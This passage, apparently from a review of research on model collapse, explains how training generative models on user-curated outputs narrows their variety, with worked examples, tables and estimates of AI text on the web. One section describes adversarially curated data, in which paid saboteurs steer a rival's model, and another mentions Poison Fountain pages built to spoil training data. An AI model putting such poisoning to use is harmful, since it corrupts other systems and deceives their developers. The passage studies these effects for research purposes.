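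Other work goes beyond the definitions in *Position*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averaging over many hypothetical training histories because a company trains its models only once. It defines a process as collapsing if the final model almost certainly ends up some distance from the truth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the chain of models behind it draws only on stable data sources.

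### When people choose one output from several

All of these studies assume that every output has the same chance of entering the next training set. In practice people often choose. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a repeating process:

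1. The current model produces K outputs at random.
2. A user picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and the chance of picking it is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs.
3. The next model trains on the chosen outputs and learns their proportions exactly.
4. The process starts again with the new model.

When K is very large, each round has a simple effect:

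new share = old share × e^r / (the average of e^r over all outputs)

Suppose 60% of a model's text is of one kind and 40% is of another, and people like the first kind twice as much, so e^r is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The average of e^r is 1.6, and the first kind's share becomes 0.6 × 2 / 1.6, or 75%.

With K = 2, the user sees two texts. Both are of the first kind 36% of the time. The user sees one of each kind 48% of the time and then picks the first kind in two cases out of three, which adds 32%. The first kind's new share is therefore 68%. The last column of the table shows what happens with large K if half of each round's training data is the original 60–40 mixture.

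| Round | Large K | K = 2 | Large K, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 92% | 81% | 71% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 72% |

Choosing from fewer options slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. It is slower because, with K options to choose from, no kind of output can become more than K times as common in one round.

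This happens far faster than loss by chance. In the large-K column, the odds against the second kind double every round, so its share falls below 1% after seven rounds, regardless of the amount of data.

### Why the variety in reward vanishes

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on its variance. With large K:

increase in the average = variance / current average

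In the example, the variance starts at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average rises by 0.24 / 1.6 = 0.15, from 1.6 to 1.75. After three rounds the variance is 0.07 and the next increase is only about 0.04. Selection can raise the average only while outputs differ in reward. Eventually every output has the highest reward that the first model could produce, so the variance is zero and the average stops rising.

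Some variety can survive under the theorem, because outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another. If people liked two kinds of poem equally and disliked a third, the third would vanish and the ratio between the other two would stay the same. In real data, exact ties are rare, and even a slight preference compounds.

The large-K formula also describes preference tuning. After t rounds of choosing and retraining, a model produces outputs in the same proportions as a model tuned once with β, which controls how closely tuning keeps the model to its original behaviour, set to 1/t. So a company that never tunes its models for popularity could get much the same result by training on outputs that users had already picked.

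Original data limits the drift, but the proof covers fewer cases than the table suggests. Ferbach and colleagues bound the distance from the original mixture only when curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. For a service that shows users four pictures to choose from, that means less than a quarter.

### What happened with real image generators

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated user chose 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. When the reward guiding the choices was the probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

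A second test is closer to what quality filters do. It rewarded each image according to how confident a classifier was in its own label, whatever the label was. The reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal. When only about a third of the training data was curated output and the rest was real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

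The second result supports a recurring worry in research on quality filters, that a score can favour a subject without being meant to. But the test used ten balanced classes of tiny images, so it is weak evidence of how fast the same thing would happen with text.

### Users who disagree, and users who cheat

Real readers have different tastes, but the theory assumes they all have the same one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers with graduate training in writing compared human passages with AI ones. When researchers simply prompted the AI models, the general readers chose the AI passage for writing quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, while the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. Curating data by the general readers' choices would therefore favour AI prose, which the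 trained readers' choices would remove. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another.

Disagreement among users can preserve variety if the minority is large enough. Suppose some users like the first kind of text twice as much, the rest like the second kind twice as much, and each user chooses from a large number of outputs. If the second group makes up less than a third of users, the first kind still takes over completely. If it makes up between a third and two-thirds, both kinds survive. If users are evenly split, a 60–40 mixture of the two kinds drifts back towards 50–50.

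That calculation uses a formula from *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025), which considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service. If the saboteurs' tastes correlate positively with ordinary users' tastes, the rival's model still ends up with what ordinary users like most, but this is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

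Wei and Zhang tested the effect of reversed preferences on CIFAR-10, using simulated users who preferred planes, then cars, and so on down the list. When they reversed a random 20% of the recorded preferences, the model still produced a reasonable number of planes and cars. When they reversed a carefully chosen 20%, it produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the classes users liked least. Mixing in real photographs brought the classes back towards their real proportions, but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence, though it is a fairly good outcome for someone concerned with variety.

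### Tastes that follow the model

People's tastes may also shift towards what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants changed users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. They add one step to the model of Ferbach and colleagues:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × (average features of the new model's outputs)

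Here β is the speed at which tastes adapt, not the β of preference tuning.

If the model trains only on chosen outputs, any item can become the only thing the model produces and the thing users like most, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. This resembles Music Lab's false download counts, which became real for most songs, except that here the model's output changes as well as the items' popularity.

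The experiments confirm the loss of variety more clearly than the role of changing tastes. On CIFAR-10, when users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the pictures shifted towards cats instead. The small language model GPT-2, trained on news articles in four categories, produced over 90% sport within ten rounds when users initially preferred sport. But tastes adapted very slowly in the main runs, and the researchers found that the amount of real data, not the change in tastes, drove the results. When they made tastes adapt thirty times faster, variety fell more slowly at first, because tastes moved towards the model's output, which was still varied.

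With 90% real photographs in each round, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class users had preferred at first. With 50%, planes levelled off at about half of all pictures. The researchers also prove that enough real data leads to the same end point from any starting point, but with the strength of preference used in the experiments, the proof applies only if curated outputs make up less than about one item in ten billion. They acknowledge that their bounds are worst cases, and the experiments suggest that far more curated data is safe.

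The paper's most practical result is that a developer who wants to protect rare categories would do better to add real examples of them than to add more of everything. The goal was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. A balanced set of real photographs left all four below that level, even though it made up half the training data. A set consisting almost entirely of those four classes kept them all above it while making up only a third of the data. It cost about 7% more, under assumed prices that were higher for rare classes. On news text, a similar design raised the protected category to 14%, just short of its 15% target.

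### How much AI text is reaching the corpora?

For the web, the first question is how much of the training text models have written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They estimate that this share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

They also cite a study by the company Graphite in which the share of AI text among newly published English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true, because as new pages join or replace old ones, the share among all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off.

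AI text has spread unevenly. In August 2026, it appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, 17% of pages with no English, and only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Websites that few others link to accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase since late 2021. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of American newspapers that found most AI use in small local outlets.

AI text is spreading fastest on the sites most likely to cover a particular village or breed of rabbit. A developer who avoids it by preferring well-linked sites will therefore also lose some of what people have written about such subjects.

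### Do quality filters prefer AI text?

Filters could raise or lower the share of AI text in a model's training data. If 24% of pages contained AI text and a filter kept those pages twice as often as the others, they would make up 39% of the filtered corpus.

There is some evidence that learned filters favour generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave higher scores to text from Poison Fountain, a source of generated pages meant to spoil AI training data, than to ordinary FineWeb pages. The study suggests that this is because most of the Poison Fountain text looks like technical documentation. In *It's All Training* (2026), the same classifier gave an average score of 2.23 out of 5 to 100 documents from an entirely synthetic training corpus and 1.21 to 100 documents from FineWeb.

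Neither sample represents ordinary AI text on the web, because the synthetic corpus was carefully designed and the spoiled pages imitated a genre that the classifier scores highly. The Wikipedia-style rewrites that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested give a more general clue. A language model did the rewriting, so their result also means that AI editing alone can raise a page's score above the threshold. No study here has measured how often today's filters keep AI pages compared with human pages from the same crawl, which developers would need to know.

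### Does the theory describe the web?

The K-choice model applies only to outputs that somebody chose. A shop that publishes the first product description a model writes isn't choosing by taste at all, while someone who generates ten poems and posts the best one is. The share of AI pages on the web is therefore an upper limit on the share of curated outputs. In the two-kinds example, the first kind's eventual share depends on that proportion:

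| Curated outputs in each round's data | First kind's eventual share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

At roughly today's level, with every AI page counted as curated, the first kind rises only from 60% to 65%.

Developers also filter the human text, which that calculation ignores. Suppose a filter keeps the first kind of human text three times as often as the second. The human text is then 82% the first kind before the loop begins, and adding 25% curated outputs raises the eventual share only to 84%. In this invented example, the filter adds 22 points and the loop adds two. Real data stabilises a model at the mixture the developer supplies, which here already favours the first kind.

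The effect also depends on what people select for. A pass/fail test of correctness rewards every correct answer equally. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong, 30% are right and use a well-known method, and 20% are right and use an obscure one. Keeping only the right solutions leaves 60% using the well-known method and 40% using the obscure one, the same ratio as before. If users instead choose the solutions they like, and they like the well-known method even slightly more, the obscure one eventually disappears.

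This kind of collapse is therefore less of a worry for computer-checked proofs and code that has to pass tests than for essays, pictures and advice. A rare correct method can still disappear by chance if the model produces it only a few times, as in the first table.

### Knowledge collapse

The loop may also narrow what people know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines knowledge collapse as a continuous narrowing of ideas, and describes recent theoretical work in which model collapse leads to it. In a simple model Andrew Peterson proposed in 2024, people either look for knowledge themselves or take the easier option of asking an AI system, whose answers come mostly from the middle of the range of what is known. If most people ask the AI system, the community stops sharing rare knowledge, and later learners start from a narrower base.

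In Peterson's model, unlike the others, people can respond by looking for obscure knowledge they think is valuable. A language model can't decide to look for unusual training data. The outcome depends on whether people notice what is missing, and they have little reason to look for a subject that neither their sources nor their AI systems mention.
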